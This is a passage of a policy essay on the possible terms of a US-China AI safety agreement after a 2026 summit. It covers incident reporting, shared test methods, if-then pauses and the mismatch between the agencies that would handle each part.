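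Later events only partly support the first assumption. Self-interest was apparently enough to get the United States and China to agree to communicate, but not to restrain AI development. On 14 September, President Trump wrote that the only guardrail America needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". The same day, a Chinese spokesman called the American debate "fear-mongering", according to the Fortune article *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026). At the summit ten days later, the two countries agreed on an incident channel and a regular dialogue, but announced no definition of a threat and no plan to slow down.

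Sarah Kreps of Cornell University gave a likely reason in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), saying that both governments want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI as a way to compete.

### Does cooperation need trust first?

Most of these American proposals try to do without trust. Xiao Qian, of Tsinghua University in Beijing, writes in *Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust* (2026) that people in China's diplomatic culture more often see trust as a precondition for cooperation than as its result. Xiao thinks the two countries already understand many of the same dangers but doubt each other's restraint. Even so, Xiao proposes basic safety principles for risky uses, crisis channels, and exchanges of information about AI failures. MacCarthy and Schonander want similar measures, but for different reasons.

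The Fudan researchers call chip controls the most "readily verifiable test" of sincerity in the talks. McGuire, MacCarthy, Schonander and Sheehan all refuse to bargain over chips, so the United States would probably fail this test. But China agreed to the incident channel while the controls were in place, so the controls do not prevent cooperation that requires little sacrifice, though they may prevent deeper cooperation.

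Chinese suspicion extends beyond limits on chips. Experts quoted by Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, argue that both the Americans who want to slow AI and those who refuse hope to contain China. The Townhall column *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* reports that when its American author mentioned Soviet-American cooperation on nuclear weapons at a meeting in Beijing, a Chinese counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union."

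Both sides complained at the first official AI talks, held in Geneva in May 2024. McGuire sees bad faith in the talks because Chinese diplomats used them to complain about chip controls, but American officials complained about China's "misuse of AI", according to PBS's *In first AI dialogue, US cites misuse of AI by China*. Rivals can also reach at least a minimal agreement without a near-disaster. McGuire says Soviet-American nuclear talks achieved nothing substantive until the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, but the Antarctic Treaty had banned nuclear explosions on a whole continent three years earlier.

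### What could make a cheap agreement matter?

A minimal agreement is probably worth having if it creates at least one duty whose breach the other side would notice. Five kinds of term could do this to different degrees:

| Term | Cost now | Cost later | Who could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed definitions | Very low | A breach is harder to deny | Anyone, if the text is public |
| Duty to report incidents | Embarrassment | Exposure of secret models | Victims and, sometimes, spies |
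| Shared test methods | Some technical knowledge | Pressure to act on bad results | Anyone for open models, mainly the developer for closed ones |
| Scheduled review | Officials' time | Pressure to accept stricter rules | Anyone can see whether a meeting happens |
| Rules that tighten at a set capability | None until a model reaches it | Delay, or loss of the capability | Developers and auditors, with limited checks by the rival |

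**Definitions.** The other terms depend on agreed definitions. The Shenzhen understanding has no published ones, and European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* points out a similar gap in the 2024 promise on nuclear weapons. Around the start of September, China's state broadcaster asked for a distinction between genuine security threats and technological competition. China might accept a definition because Washington would then find it harder to call every Chinese advance a threat, and the United States might accept one because China could no longer exploit vague wording. Neither government can be sure whose model will meet the definition first.

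Secrecy is a serious obstacle to agreeing on what counts as a threat. An American executive order of June 2026 set up a classified test to decide which models need government review, because publishing the threshold could reveal what the United States knows about hacking. Negotiators may therefore have to define threats by events that outsiders can recognise, such as a model breaking into another company's network, rather than by test scores.

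**Incident reports.** A list of such events would also define what each side must report. The Hugging Face attack would qualify. Governments could hide an accident inside a laboratory, but hiding an attack on a foreign company is riskier because the company may discover it. Reporting would probably burden the United States more at first, because its companies have the most advanced models. Still, both countries have a reason to sign, because either could suffer from the other's accident or mistake it for an attack. The European Leadership Network recommends testing hotlines regularly, and a missed test call would reveal a problem before a crisis.

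Singer (2026), a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, argues in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* that sharing test methods would be a good starting point. He reports that the Shanghai AI Laboratory's tests for extreme risks gave results similar to Anthropic's. He would share ways of organising "red teams", who try to make a model misbehave, but not the prompts that extract sensitive data or specialist knowledge of biology. Both countries could gain from better tests before they know which one will build the more dangerous model.

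An agreement on methods alone would give the United States more information about Chinese models than it would give China about American ones. Americans can download most leading Chinese models and test them without permission, but Chinese researchers cannot do the same with closed American models. Anthropic, for example, refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to its Mythos model.

A fixed date for review lets a government accept a weak rule without promising to accept a stronger one. Arms treaties often went five years between reviews, which would be far too slow for AI. McGuire says AI's hacking ability doubles every four months. At that rate it would grow eightfold in a year and more than 30,000-fold in five. Even if he overstates the speed, negotiators would need to meet at least yearly. They could still fail to agree on anything new, but the public would know if a meeting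 was cancelled.

An "if-then" commitment requires a particular safeguard once a model shows a particular ability, so the rules tighten as models become more capable. People can accept such a rule without agreeing on whether the danger is imminent (Carnegie Endowment, 2024). A government that thinks the ability will never appear expects never to have to add the safeguard.

Which country a pause puts at a disadvantage depends on the details. Suppose each developer must pause for three months when its model first reaches a set threshold, and China is eight months behind the United States. The American developer pauses at month 0 and resumes at month 3. The Chinese developer reaches the threshold at month 8 and resumes at month 11, so the gap is still eight months. If China ignores the rule, the gap shrinks to five months. The United States therefore loses ground mainly if China cheats or learns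 something during the American pause.

Other designs would be harder to accept. A freeze at today's levels would keep China in second place, while a permanent ceiling at the threshold would let it catch up completely. The temporary pause avoids both results. But it would require each country to hold back just when the new ability looks most valuable, so each would need some way to check that the other had stopped. A developer could also evade the rule by testing too carelessly to find the ability.

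### Who would speak for each government?

Each of these terms needs officials who understand the models and have the power to act on what they learn. Neither country has a single body with both the understanding and the power, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, which calls this the "expertise-authority gap".

In Washington, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, has the most experience testing advanced models. It cannot stop a release, and companies cooperate voluntarily. In April 2026 the White House pushed out its new head after four days, and in June officials reportedly told it to stop publishing evaluations while they implemented the executive order. The National Security Agency has much more influence, but as a spy agency it is an awkward partner for China. The Energy Department has tested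 Anthropic's models for nuclear risks in a top-secret setting since 2024. Bessent leads the talks from the Treasury, which has few staff for this work and no history of evaluating AI.

China has a similar problem. The Cyberspace Administration can require security assessments before companies release AI services, but its main concern is online information. The foreign ministry negotiates but does not control the industrial, security or military agencies that a serious agreement would affect. CAISI's nearest counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, is a network of institutions, not a government agency. Its leading figures include the former vice foreign minister Fu Ying and the computer scientist Andrew Yao, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). They are well connected but have no formal authority to negotiate. Some of the network's members test models, but the network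 itself does not.

The Geneva talks suffered from this mismatch. MacCarthy and Schonander report that the United States sent technical experts while China sent political and foreign policy officials. Asia Society, however, describes the American side as mostly generalists too, and blames the lack of technical capacity and authority for the channel's collapse when the American administration changed. Trump's return may explain the collapse just as well, since a new president can abandon even a channel staffed by experts.

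The institutional problem could also delay an agreement that both leaders want. Officials might agree to report dangerous incidents, then find that the people who receive the reports cannot judge them and the people who can judge them lack access to the leadership. Each country could instead name one office to receive reports, run agreed tests and reach its leaders quickly. Neither country would give up any military capability, and each would soon notice if the other's office did not answer. But the agencies that now share this work would lose power, so they have good reason to resist.
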